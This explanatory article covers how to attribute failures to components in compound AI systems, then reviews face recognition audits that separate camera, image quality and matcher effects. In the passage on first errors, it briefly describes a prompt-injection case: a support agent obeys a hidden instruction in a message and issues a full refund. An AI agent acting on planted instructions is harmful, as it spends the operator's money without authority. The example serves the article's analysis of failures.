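# Finding which component caused a failure in a compound AI system

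## What it means to blame one component

A compound AI system produces its output using several interacting parts, at least one of them a model that learned its behaviour from data. Examples include a chatbot that searches the web and a passport gate that combines a camera, a program that finds the face in the picture and a program that compares that face with the passport photo. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) distinguished these systems from AI models, which they defined as statistical models, such as one that predicts the next piece of a text. They argued that developers were increasingly getting their best results from compound systems, and reported a finding by the software company Databricks that 60% of businesses' language-model applications used some form of document search.

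When a compound system gives a wrong answer or hurts somebody, its operators want to know which part to repair. Failure attribution means naming the component or step that caused a failure, with evidence for the claim. Zaharia and colleagues expected this to be difficult, because it is easy to track the success rate of a spam filter but much harder to debug an agent that does the same job through a varying number of steps and outside calls. Some of the difficulty is practical, since records go missing and the parts may belong to different companies. The rest is logical, because "the part that caused the failure" has several meanings, and people can reason correctly and still name different parts.

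### A document assistant and its tests

A company might have an assistant that answers employees' questions from its handbooks. When somebody asks how many days of leave carry over into next year, a search program picks a few passages from the handbooks, and a language model reads them with the question and writes an answer. The search program and the model are both components, because each has its own input and output, so an engineer can test or replace one without touching the other. Ordinary code pastes the passages into the model's instructions and shows the answer on a screen. If the assistant can also act, such as by filing the leave request, that code has to offer the model tools and keep a memory of earlier steps. Engineers use the term "scaffold", or "harness", for the code, prompts, memory and tools that turn a language model into an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from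 the AI company Anthropic, points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the scaffold together.

A trace is the step-by-step record of what each component received and produced in one run. For the leave question, it would hold the search query, the passages, the full text sent to the model, and the answer. A trace does not establish what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by writing that it has booked the flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

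An end-to-end test gives the whole system an input and judges only the final outcome, for example by asking the assistant about leave and checking the number it returns. A component test examines one part alone, on inputs the tester chooses, for example by giving the model the correct page and checking whether it reads off the correct number. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026), a paper on tracing faults through chains of neural networks, explains that end-to-end tests show that a failure occurred but not which part caused it. Component tests miss faults that arise between the parts and don't show how an error spreads. In the assistant, the search may find the right page and the model may read pages well, while the code between them cuts the page off one line above the number.

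### Finding the first error and finding the fix

Suppose the assistant answers "ten days" but the current handbook allows five. An engineer can ask three questions that people often treat as one: where the first error occurred, which fix would have prevented the wrong answer, and who is responsible for it.

To find the first error, the engineer reads the trace from the start. For example, the search may have returned the 2019 handbook. This takes little effort and is better than blaming the most visible error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a typical chain in a team of AI workers: one makes a planning error, another acts reasonably on the corrupted plan, and a third exposes the defect when a check finally runs. Blaming the third worker confuses detecting the error with causing it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a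 message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey and calls the refund tool in the next step. The tool call moves the money, but it carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

However, an engineer reading from the top can find only the errors that a check would catch. Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that the first component to fail a check may have failed because of a subtler fault further up that no check covered. An early error may also be harmless, since the model can still give the right number after the search returns the wrong handbook.

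An engineer may prefer to ask what would have prevented the failure. In the replacement test, the engineer replaces or corrects one component's output, reruns the rest, and sees whether the outcome changes. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineers, explains the test with a program that looks for Siamese cats. A detector finds the cat and crops the picture, then a classifier names the breed. Suppose the program misses a Siamese cat and the crop is poor. The engineer draws the correct box by hand and runs the classifier on the new crop. The detector is at fault if the classifier now gets the breed right; otherwise the classifier is. In a longer pipeline, the engineer works from the front, perfecting one output after another, and attributes the error to the first component whose correction fixes the result. If no earlier correction fixes it, the engineer attributes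 the error to the last component.

The test needs someone who knows what the perfect output would have been. Ng acknowledges that these methods work best on tasks people can do themselves. Sometimes the perfect output doesn't exist. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) covers bank forecasts that multiply the outputs of several models, one of which predicts how much the bank loses when a borrower defaults. If a borrower never defaults, there is no true loss to substitute for the prediction. Mei and Lin adopt the reasonable convention of using the model's own prediction as the true value, so this component gets no blame for those loans.

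### One hundred questions

Suppose the company tests its assistant on 100 questions, and the search finds the right documents for 80 of them. The model answers 90% of those 80 correctly, which gives 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. For the other 20 questions it has the wrong documents, but it still answers 10% correctly, by luck or from general knowledge, which gives 2 right answers and 18 wrong ones. In total, the assistant gets 74 questions right and 26 wrong.

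If we blame the component that erred first, the search is responsible for 18 failures, in which it went wrong before the model received any input. The model is responsible for the 8 in which it failed after the search had worked correctly.

The replacement test gives different figures. With a perfect search, the model would always have the right documents and would answer 90 of the 100 questions correctly. With a perfect model, meaning for now one that never errs when it has the right documents, the system would answer 82 correctly, counting the 80 for which the search finds the right documents and the 2 lucky ones.

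| Search | Model | Correct answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| as built | as built | 74 | – |
| perfect | as built | 90 | 16 |
| as built | perfect | 82 | 8 |
| perfect | perfect | 100 | 26 |

Perfecting the search alone gains 16 correct answers and perfecting the model alone gains 8, a total of 24, but perfecting both gains 26. The extra 2 are an interaction, an effect of two components together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. If we assume for simplicity that the 2 lucky questions stay right whatever happens to the search, the extra 2 come from the 18 failures that began with the wrong documents. A perfect search alone fixes 16 of these. The other 2 need both repairs, because the model would have failed on them even with the right documents.

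The order in which the components are perfected now matters. An engineer who perfects the search first credits it with 16 answers and the model with the remaining 10, while one who starts with the model credits the model with 8 and the search with 18. Ng admits that swapping two components can change the result slightly but thinks the guidance is still good enough. That is true for this assistant, since the search comes out worse either way.

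Which component gets the most blame can depend on the order in which the components are corrected. Mei and Lin give the example of a sales forecast that multiplies price by volume. The model predicts a price of $2 and a volume of 16, so sales of $32. The real price is $1 and the real volume is 10, so sales are $10 and the forecast is $22 too high. Correcting the price first removes $16 of the error, leaving $6 for the volume. Correcting the volume first removes $12, leaving $10 for the price. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Ng takes an invented face recognition pipeline and substitutes the true output for one component after another. Accuracy rises from 85% to 85.1% with perfect background removal, to 91% when perfect face detection is added, to 95% when the eyes are also correct, and finally to 100%. Ng concludes that face detection and the eyes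 offer the most room for improvement, but the gains from each component might have been different in another order.

One way out is to try every order and take the average. That average is the Shapley value, which, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts, Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to assess what a player can expect from a game with many players. Here the players are repairs and the prize is 26 correct answers. The search gains 16 if it comes first and 18 if it comes second:

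search: ½ × 16 + ½ × 18 = 17

model: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

The shares must always add up to the total, which here is 26. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* calls this property efficiency and lists two more conditions. Symmetry means that relabelling the players only relabels their shares, and linearity means that the shares for two sets of questions add up to the shares for the combined set. In the assistant, averaging only splits the 2 questions that need both repairs, giving one to each component. For the sales forecast, it gives $13 to the price and $9 to the volume. Averaging takes much more work as components are added, because two components have 2 orders, three have 6 and ten have more than 3.6 million. For long runs, Shah therefore estimates the average from a random sample of orders.

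The search is therefore to blame for 16, 17 or 18 failures and the model for 8 or 9, depending on the method. These counts are all correct, but they measure different things. The first-error count records where each failure began and assigns 18 to the search, including 2 that repairing the search alone would not have fixed. The single repairs predict what the company would gain by fixing one part and leaving the other as it is, so a manager with money for one repair this year should compare the 16 for the search with the 8 for the model. The Shapley value divides the whole shortfall in a way that doesn't depend on which part is repaired first, which suits a report on the overall state of the system. Its 17 for the search is an average rather than a forecast, because repairing the search gains 16 answers if the model has not been repaired and 18 if it has. The gaps between the methods are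 small because only 2 questions need both repairs, and they would grow if more questions did.

All of these figures also depend on what counts as a perfect model. Suppose the company counts wrong answers instead of right ones, and defines a perfect model as one that says it cannot find the answer when the documents do not fit the question. A perfect model alone then prevents all 26 wrong answers, while a perfect search alone still prevents 16. The Shapley value now gives 8 to the search and 18 to the model, almost the reverse of the earlier result, although the assistant and its 26 failures are the same. Ng's cat example has the same problem. The crop was bad, but a skilled person could still have recognised the breed from it, and Ng calls the case ambiguous.

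### When either fix would do, and when only both will

The cat example is a failure that either of two fixes would prevent. Suppose the assistant's search returns the 2019 handbook with the year printed on the page, and the model ignores the year. The current handbook would have led to the right answer, and a model that noticed the date would have held back. Each component therefore looks fully to blame under the replacement test. Shah shows that the effects then add up to about 2 for a single failure, but that they can also fall to about 0. If the model gets another try when the search is rerun, it will probably do well enough that the search seems not to matter. Ng's procedure would blame the search only because it comes first in the pipeline. He says that when such cases are few, the engineer can decide them any way he likes and the totals will hardly change.

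In the opposite case, the failure goes away only when both components are fixed. Suppose the search returns the wrong handbook, and the model would have misread the table in the right one. Fixing either component alone leaves the answer wrong, so an engineer who tests one repair at a time will wrongly clear both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the same problem with the standard legal test. Under that test, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, so when each of two acts was enough by itself, neither counts as a cause. Courts in the English-speaking world still hold such defendants liable.

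In both cases the Shapley value gives each component one half. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two identical models, either of which delivers the full value alone, each receive half the credit, so the score doesn't show that one of them is redundant. Someone planning repairs needs to know which case applies, because a single repair is enough in one and wasted in the other. Keeping the table of all four combinations, rather than only the two averages, preserves this information.

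A measure from the philosophy of causation does distinguish these cases. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If fixing either search or the model would prevent the failure, nothing else has to change, and each has a degree of 1. If both fixes are necessary, one other thing has to change, and each has a degree of 1/2. The degrees need not add up to a fixed total.

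In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, so the simple but-for test does not count her throw as a cause, even though it was her rock that broke the bottle. A record of which rock hit resolves the case, and in an AI system that record is the trace. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a method for auditing fleets of machines under AI control. The method first checks whether the effect of each command actually reached the accident, and only then considers what would have happened without that command.

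Because causes can combine in so many ways, requiring that each failure be blamed on one component seems too strict. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of attribution methods assume a single root cause, although failures in teams of AI agents often have several plausible explanations. Some researchers still assign each failure a single cause by looking for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

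### Cause and responsibility

A component can cause a failure, but responsibility in the ordinary sense falls on people and organisations. It depends on what they had agreed to do and what they could have known, which this arithmetic does not measure. The search program returned the 2019 handbook, but perhaps the personnel department never removed it, or the supplier had warned that the search ignores dates, or a manager put the assistant into service knowing that it got 26 answers in 100 wrong.

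Chockler and Halpern use "responsibility" for a purely causal measure and "blame" for a separate one that takes into account what a person knew. If a doctor gives a drug and the patient dies of a side effect, the treatment caused the death, perhaps with a degree of responsibility of 1, but a doctor who had no way of knowing about the side effect may deserve no blame. In another of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 because that was his expected degree of responsibility before he fired. They say the degree of blame still doesn't settle the moral question, since it leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done.

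Du and Chen take a more practical approach and report four findings separately: which duties were in force, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. This is useful because one finding can hold when another does not. Suppose the assistant's operator had promised to refresh the search index every week and skipped a week, but the leave policy had not changed in that time. The operator breached a duty, but the breach made no difference. A label that names one culprit cannot record this, or an omission such as a supervisor not ordering a halt they should have ordered, since no step in the trace corresponds to the missing order. Du and Chen intend their findings to inform human and legal judgment, not replace it.

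### Why harm is harder than a wrong answer

The failure on the leave question is easy to investigate because anyone with the current handbook can see within a minute that the answer is wrong, and an engineer can rerun the assistant the same afternoon. Harm is often harder to recognize and reproduce.

A serious failure may be too rare to show up in testing. If one answer in 10,000 does serious damage, a test of 100 questions has about a 1% chance of producing such an answer, and without one there is no failure to attribute to a component. Average scores make these failures even harder to see. In *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025) generated tests from explicit descriptions of how a system should behave in particular situations, and found failure rates twice as high as on test sets assembled by people.

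Harm may also come long after the answer that caused it. The employee reads "ten days" in March and loses five of them in December. By then the company may have replaced the handbook, the search index and the model, so a replacement test would run on a different assistant from the one that gave the answer.

People may also disagree about whether there was any harm. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test task, but concedes that for open-ended research, experts may disagree even about whether an answer is complete. Suppose an employee asks about sick leave and gets a correct answer in a tone that puts her off applying. If one reviewer counts this as a failure and another does not, they will have different lists of failures and may blame different components, even if they use the same method to assign blame.

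## Face recognition audits that separated camera, image quality and matching

Face recognition avoids some of these difficulties. The tester usually knows who stood in front of the camera, so the right answer is clear, and the parts often come from different companies and can be combined in many ways. Auditors have used both facts to study why these systems work less well for some groups of people than for others, and whether the camera or the matching software is the cause.

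### From the camera to the decision

A passport gate checks whether the traveller is the person in the passport photo. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps. A camera takes a picture, a detector finds the face, and the software straightens and crops the face to a standard position. Many systems then check the picture's quality and ask for another if it is poor. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding, and does the same for the passport photo. The software then compares the two lists and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the gate treats the two faces as the same person. The network and the comparison together make up the matcher.

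The camera may fail to capture the person, the detector may miss the face, or the quality check may reject every picture. Any of these can leave the system with no usable image to compare, which is called a failure to acquire. If a picture does get through, the score can still land on the wrong side of the threshold because the picture is too dark or the network picks up too little of what distinguishes this face from others. A false non-match rejects the right person, and a false match accepts a stranger. Kotwal and Marcel (2025) explain in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* that raising the threshold lets in fewer strangers but rejects more of the right people.

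Error rates that count only comparisons can make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a gate fails to photograph 5 travellers in 100 and wrongly rejects 1 of the other 95. Its false non-match rate is about 1%, but 6 of the 100 travellers can't get through.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's report on differences between demographic groups, that nearly all systems apply one score threshold to everybody. If the software tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group, that group has more false matches. The report also separates differences in scores from differences in outcomes. One group can get lower scores than another when the software compares images of the same person, yet have no extra rejections, provided the scores stay above the threshold.

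### Technology, scenario and operational tests

A technology test, one of three types that biometric testers distinguish, runs algorithms on a stored collection of images. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Every algorithm runs on the same photographs, so a difference between two algorithms cannot come from the camera, and the collection is big enough to measure very rare errors. But the collection does not include travellers whom the camera failed to photograph, so the test cannot measure those failures.

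In a scenario test, volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of its real setting. In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) write that each test is designed around one use, such as a land border, and uses newly taken pictures. One of the aims they list is to direct engineers to the main causes of error.

An operational test measures a system while its real users are using it. Only this kind of test includes the real lighting and queue, but the tester often doesn't know who the travellers are, and the records show no error when the gate admits an impostor. Even when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested eight methods that its own agencies use, it relied on volunteers to compare results across skin tones, according to the news site MeriTalk.

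### Crossing cameras with algorithms

Since 2018, DHS has run scenario tests called the Biometric Technology Rallies at a facility in Maryland. The first rally focused on cameras. In later rallies, volunteers passed through every camera system, and every matching algorithm ran on the images each camera delivered. Five cameras and ten algorithms make 50 complete systems, all tested on the same people.

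A camera that does badly with all ten algorithms is probably at fault, and so is an algorithm that does badly with pictures from all five cameras. Testing every camera with every algorithm also reveals interactions between them. Suppose camera A identifies 99% of volunteers with algorithm 1 and 98% with algorithm 2, while camera B identifies 94% and 85%. Switching to algorithm 2 lowers the identification rate by 1 percentage point with camera A and by 9 with camera B. Algorithm 2 works well on good pictures but not on bad ones, so a test that used only camera A would have made it look almost as good as algorithm 1.

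Defense Daily reported that in a 2019 test, one camera, which took part under the alias Teton, reached 100% identification with four algorithms and 96.5% with a fifth. The pictures evidently held enough information to identify everybody, so the missing 3.5% was due to the fifth algorithm.

The 2021 DHS Biometric Rally tested 5 cameras and 10 algorithms on 601 volunteers, simulating an identity check that took under five seconds per person with no staff operating the equipment. The trade news site Biometric Update reports in *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) that about three quarters of the errors occurred when the picture was taken and one quarter in matching. On average, the systems identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of people with darker skin, but the best system made no errors on people with darker skin.

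In 2022, DHS tested every combination of 4 cameras and 10 algorithms on 575 volunteers, who walked through in groups of two or four. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reported that this time the cameras accounted for 97% of the errors overall, and for most of the errors in 36 of the 40 combinations. All but a few algorithms matched at least 99% of the pictures they received. The best combination still identified only 97.4% of people, because an algorithm can't match someone without a picture. On average, the systems identified 91.4% of people with darker skin in groups of two and 88.8% in groups of four. In one comparison between demographic groups, 36 of the 40 combinations met the DHS threshold and one algorithm did badly, as would be expected if a single algorithm failed with all four cameras.

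The rise from three quarters to 97% may reflect different test conditions rather than worse cameras. Masks were a focus of the 2021 rally, and a mask hides much of the face from the matcher. In 2022 people walked in groups, and a camera can easily miss somebody in a group. The head of the DHS biometrics centre told Defense Daily that the 2022 camera errors consisted of failing to detect or photograph everyone.

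That answer suggests that DHS assigned each error to the stage where the attempt failed, much like the first-error count for the leave assistant. This method would count a dark photo that is accepted but then gets a low score as a matching error, even if a better photo would have prevented it. The cameras' true share of errors could therefore be higher than the rally results indicate.

The "cameras" DHS tested were whole acquisition systems supplied by companies, including the software that finds faces and picks the best shot. Pairing these systems with different matchers cannot separate the effect of the lens from that of the software. This matters because Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, found a fault in such software in a kiosk.

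### Skin tone and same-person scores

Darker skin reflects less light, so a camera with poor exposure records less detail in it. If this is why some people get low scores, the effect should vary by camera. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) tested this with data from the 2018 rally, which had 11 cameras and one matching algorithm. People whose skin reflected less light got lower same-person scores, and the size of the difference depended on the camera. Because the matching algorithm was the same throughout, it cannot by itself explain why the effect varied between cameras.

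Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm from the 2019 and 2020 rallies. For each combination, they fitted a formula that predicted a volunteer's same-person score from gender, glasses, race, eye colour, handedness, age, height and measured skin lightness, then dropped the factors that didn't improve the prediction. Skin lightness remained in 61% of the formulas and race in 6%, and every formula that included race also included skin lightness.

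In the same analysis, taller people got lower scores, which Sirotin and Vemury attributed to the height of the camera. Men got higher scores than women in 46% of the formulas, but this effect was less than half as common when the reference photo was taken on the same day. Much of the gender gap therefore seems to come from changes in appearance between the two photos, which a better camera would do little to address.

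With more data, Vemury and Sirotin found skin-tone effects in 85 of 158 combinations. Scores varied with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as white. Failures to acquire were also more common for people with darker skin. A later DHS report on 158 combinations and 949 people found lower scores for darker skin in 57% of combinations, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023). That differs slightly from Vemury and Sirotin's 85 of 158, which is 54%. These are differences in scores, and many of them may never have led to a rejection. In one set of rally results that Vemury and Sirotin present, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the worst had a gap of 10 points between skin tones.

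NIST's technology test partly supports this. In US mugshots, false non-matches were more common for Asian and American Indian people than for Black and white people. In border photos, they were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality, since mugshots are taken to a standard meant to give good pictures of people of all races, while border officers work quickly and in whatever light there is. The two collections also contain different people, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rallies, in which the same volunteers faced every camera.

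All of this depends on measuring skin tone accurately, which photographs do poorly. The rally researchers pressed a colormeter, a device with its own light, against each volunteer's face. Its lightness readings ranged from 23 to 66 across more than 1,000 people. According to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*, photographs of one person, taken on the same day in the same light with different biometric cameras, gave values from 30 to 71. That range is almost as wide as the one the colormeter measured across all the volunteers.

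An auditor who estimates skin tone from photos can therefore identify the wrong cause. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) simulated data in which skin lightness affected the scores and race had no effect of its own. When they added noise to the lightness measurements, the statistical procedure could select race as the cause. Race is correlated with skin tone, so when skin tone is measured poorly, race becomes the better predictor.

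A more direct check is to correct the image and see how the score changes. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) balanced the brightness of faces in photographs of Black and white women to try to narrow the gap between the two groups' same-person scores. Kotwal and Marcel report that scores improved for both groups. This supports brightness as a cause of low scores, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the gap narrowed.

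### False matches between strangers

Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality application photos, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false matches than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged people.

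Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed part of this pattern and had low false match rates on East Asian faces. All the algorithms ran on the same photographs, so poor pictures of East Asian people cannot fully explain the pattern. The algorithms themselves must differ, and the faces used to train them are an obvious candidate for the cause.

Grother's 2026 talk includes results for one algorithm that still show large differences between groups. Its threshold was meant to give about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons. For two men aged 20 to 35, both born in Poland, the rate was about 1 in 24,000. For two born in Ghana, it was about 1 in 1,550, some fifteen times higher. The ratio for one algorithm is weak evidence about others, but an owner who trusted the nominal rate would greatly underestimate false matches for some travellers.

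*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes experiments in which Krishnapriya and colleagues found little evidence that dark skin leads directly to false matches. To keep race constant, they used only photos of Black men, taken from MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photos. They ran two matchers and, from each one's results, took pairs of photos of different men with scores high enough to risk a false match, and other pairs with middling scores. If dark skin led directly to false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have shown darker skin. Three people rated the skin tone in every photo, and the ratings hardly differed between the two sets of pairs. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the work with six raters, an automatic rating and photos corrected for colour against the grey background.

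This is good evidence that skin tone doesn't drive the false matches among these men. But the test covers only part of the skin-tone range, because the raters placed almost nobody in the two lightest categories, and it doesn't show what does cause the higher rate. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, looked for a cause in the matchers. Shared race and gender contributed about 10% of the variation in similarity scores, according to Biometric Update's *DHS suggests face biometrics bias reduction method, quantifies demographic effects*. A matcher that scores strangers as more similar because they share a race or gender will confuse them more often, however good the photos are. Howard and colleagues note that, as a result, an innocent man is more likely than an innocent woman to be falsely matched to a most-wanted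 list made up mostly of men.

Picture quality still has some effect. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 MORPH photos. They compared photos of different people in pairs where both were well exposed, both too dark or both too bright. They used an open matcher, ArcFace, and an unnamed commercial one. For each matcher, they set the threshold so that white men had 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons and applied it to everyone. The table gives false matches per million comparisons. Its badly exposed pairs are very dark for Black people and very bright for white people, because those are the common faults in each group.

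| Pairs of strangers | ArcFace, well exposed | ArcFace, badly exposed | Commercial, well exposed | Commercial, badly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 96 | 255 | 96 | 166 |
| White women | 359 | 1,014 | 528 | 921 |
| Black men | 374 | 462 | 34 | 51 |
| Black women | 3,273 | 5,188 | 263 | 285 |

Bad exposure raises the rate in every row, for both matchers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to lost detail, because a face that is nearly all dark or nearly all bright has fewer features to distinguish it from another. They found the best results in a brightness band that contained 62% of the photos of white men and 59% of those of white women, but only 24% of those of Black men and 28% of those of Black women. They conclude that image quality causes part of the difference in accuracy between groups.

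Exposure appears to explain the smaller part of the gap. With good exposure, ArcFace still gave Black women 34 times as many false matches as white men, while exposure alone changed every rate in the table by less than a factor of 3. The choice of matcher mattered more. On the same photographs, the false match rate for Black men was about four times that for white men with ArcFace, but about a third of it with the commercial matcher. Wu and colleagues cannot explain the reversal. They know that ArcFace's training data did not overlap with MORPH, but they don't know whether the commercial matcher's did, so the commercial matcher may have had an advantage on these faces.

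These results don't contradict the finding of Krishnapriya and colleagues, because the brightness of a face in a photo depends not only on skin tone but also on lighting and exposure, which a photographer can change. Grother also describes false matches with causes unrelated to skin. An image of only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score when compared with a photo of a different person, and the false match rate rises as the head turns away from the camera.

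### Quality scores that depend on the matcher

The quality check sits between the camera and the matcher, but it is not necessarily neutral. Sirotin and Vemury hold that quality should be a property of the picture and not of the person in it. Many of the best quality programs instead rate a picture by how useful it is for recognition, which in practice means how useful it is to a particular matcher.

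SER-FIQ scores a picture's quality by running it through 100 versions of the matcher's own network, each with a random part switched off. The more similar the 100 resulting embeddings are, the higher the score. The score predicts recognition errors very well, but if the matcher produces inconsistent embeddings for some group's faces, those faces get low scores even when the photos are good.

*Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2020) tested four quality programs with two matchers for this effect. One matcher, FaceNet, wrongly rejected 10.79% of same-person pairs for white people, 33.90% for Asian people and 31.34% for Black people. When the researchers raised the required quality using SER-FIQ, the shares of Asian and Black faces among the remaining pictures fell. Another program, trained on photographs of which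 about 80% showed Black people, still tended to rate Black faces lower when used with ArcFace. Terhörst and colleagues therefore attribute the bias more to the matcher's embeddings than to the quality program's training photos. However, a commercial program showed little difference between ethnic groups, and another program gave its highest ratings to Asian faces.

A low score could also be correct, if the photos of some group were worse. In *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, Babnik and Štruc (2022) provide some evidence that this is not the full explanation. They took 20,000 photos of 800 people, with equal numbers by race and sex, and measured how quickly false non-matches fell as they discarded the lowest-rated photos. Rating programs made for faces generally helped most with white faces. Three general programs, which rate any kind of image and take no account of face recognition,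 did not favour any one race overall, but they were also much worse at predicting recognition errors. Across all eight programs, those that performed better tended to favour white faces more. Babnik and Štruc infer that much of the bias comes from the matcher.

This makes it harder to say which component failed. Suppose a matcher does poorly on dark faces, and a quality program built on that matcher rejects pictures of them. Each rejection is a failure to acquire, which anyone counting errors by stage will attribute to the camera. The matcher's error rate improves, because the comparisons it would have got wrong never happen. To find the source, a tester would have to switch off the quality check, or replace it with one that doesn't depend on the matcher, and run the same pictures again.

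### The dispute over camera and algorithm

After the 2022 rally, DHS named "the camera, not the face recognition algorithm" as the major source of error, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. The rallies support this for the people they tested, because the matchers were near-perfect and the cameras missed volunteers. The finding that skin-tone effects change with the camera also supports it.

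The evidence that algorithms are at fault comes mostly from false matches. NIST found large differences between algorithms on identical photos, and so did Wu and colleagues. Kotwal and Marcel cite two other studies. Phillips and colleagues found in 2011 that algorithms from Western and East Asian developers each did better on the majority group of the developers' own region, and Dooley and colleagues found in 2023 that a network's design and settings affect how unequal its results are. Kotwal and Marcel also warn that isolating the algorithm's effect requires systems that differ only in the algorithm, which is hard to arrange because so many other factors affect the score.

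The rallies and NIST have largely measured different errors. The rallies mainly count people whom the system should have identified and didn't. They are too small to measure false matches well. Their 601 volunteers form about 180,000 pairs, and at a rate of 1 in 33,000 only five or six would match falsely, too few to compare groups. NIST has millions of photos and can measure such rates, but it starts with existing photos, so it doesn't test the camera. An airport worried about stranding passengers should look first at its cameras. For police searching a database for a suspect, false matches are the greater concern, and a better camera will not remove the differences between groups that come from the matcher.

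When a picture is badly exposed, the evidence doesn't favour blaming either the camera or the matcher. Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* reported that errors with darker-skinned volunteers in the 2020 rally came from both acquisition and matching. If a matcher fails on an underexposed face, either a better exposure or a matcher that tolerates dark pictures might have prevented the error. In 2021, a matcher from the company Paravision identified people of every skin tone without error, but only with the most accurate camera. Thales, which entered two camera systems in 2022, had already changed its camera technology during development after running into some of the same problems.

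## A face recognition kiosk traced to its face detector

Most errors in the DHS rallies occurred at the camera stage, but the rallies tested each company's acquisition system as a single unit. Cook and colleagues looked for the faulty part inside one such unit. They ran a scenario test of two kiosks that photograph travellers, both already in limited use, to see whether they were ready for wide deployment.

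Each of 624 volunteers used System A and then System B. The volunteer stood on a floor marker while the kiosk tried to return one picture of the face that passed its built-in quality check. System A ran by itself, while System B had an operator who started the capture and announced when it was over but answered no questions. System A used a proprietary face detector, and System B used one from OpenCV, a free image-processing library whose Python version is downloaded more than half a million times a day.

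System A failed to acquire 2 people (0.32%) and System B failed to acquire 44 (7.05%). Both kiosks missed one person, only B missed another 43, and only A missed one. If the kiosks had been equally good at acquiring people, the 44 people missed by just one kiosk would have split about evenly between them, so chance can't explain the result.

### Who System B missed

System B failed for 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of white volunteers. It failed for 15.4% of people with glasses and 3.3% of those without, and for 24.1% of people with a head covering and 4.6% of the rest. Men failed twice as often as women, and people over 60 more than twice as often as those aged 31 to 45. Among the volunteers with the darkest skin, the rate was 17.7%. (One table in the paper lists 429 people as wearing glasses at System B and 195 as not wearing them. The numbers must be the wrong way round, because 15.4%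 of 429 is 66 people, more than the kiosk missed in total.)

These comparisons overlap. Older people wear glasses more often, for example, so a difference between age groups may really be an effect of glasses. Cook and colleagues separated the factors with a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the odds of failure, meaning the number of failures for each success. They started with seven factors: race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, glasses and head covering. They then removed and restored factors to find the formula with the lowest value of the Bayesian information criterion:

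BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted quantities in the formula, n is the number of people, and L is how probable the formula makes the observed results. The first term penalises every extra quantity, so a factor stays only if it improves the predictions enough. Four factors stayed:

ln(odds of failure) = −4.23 − 0.63 × lightness + 1.90 × head covering + 1.92 × glasses + 0.52 × age

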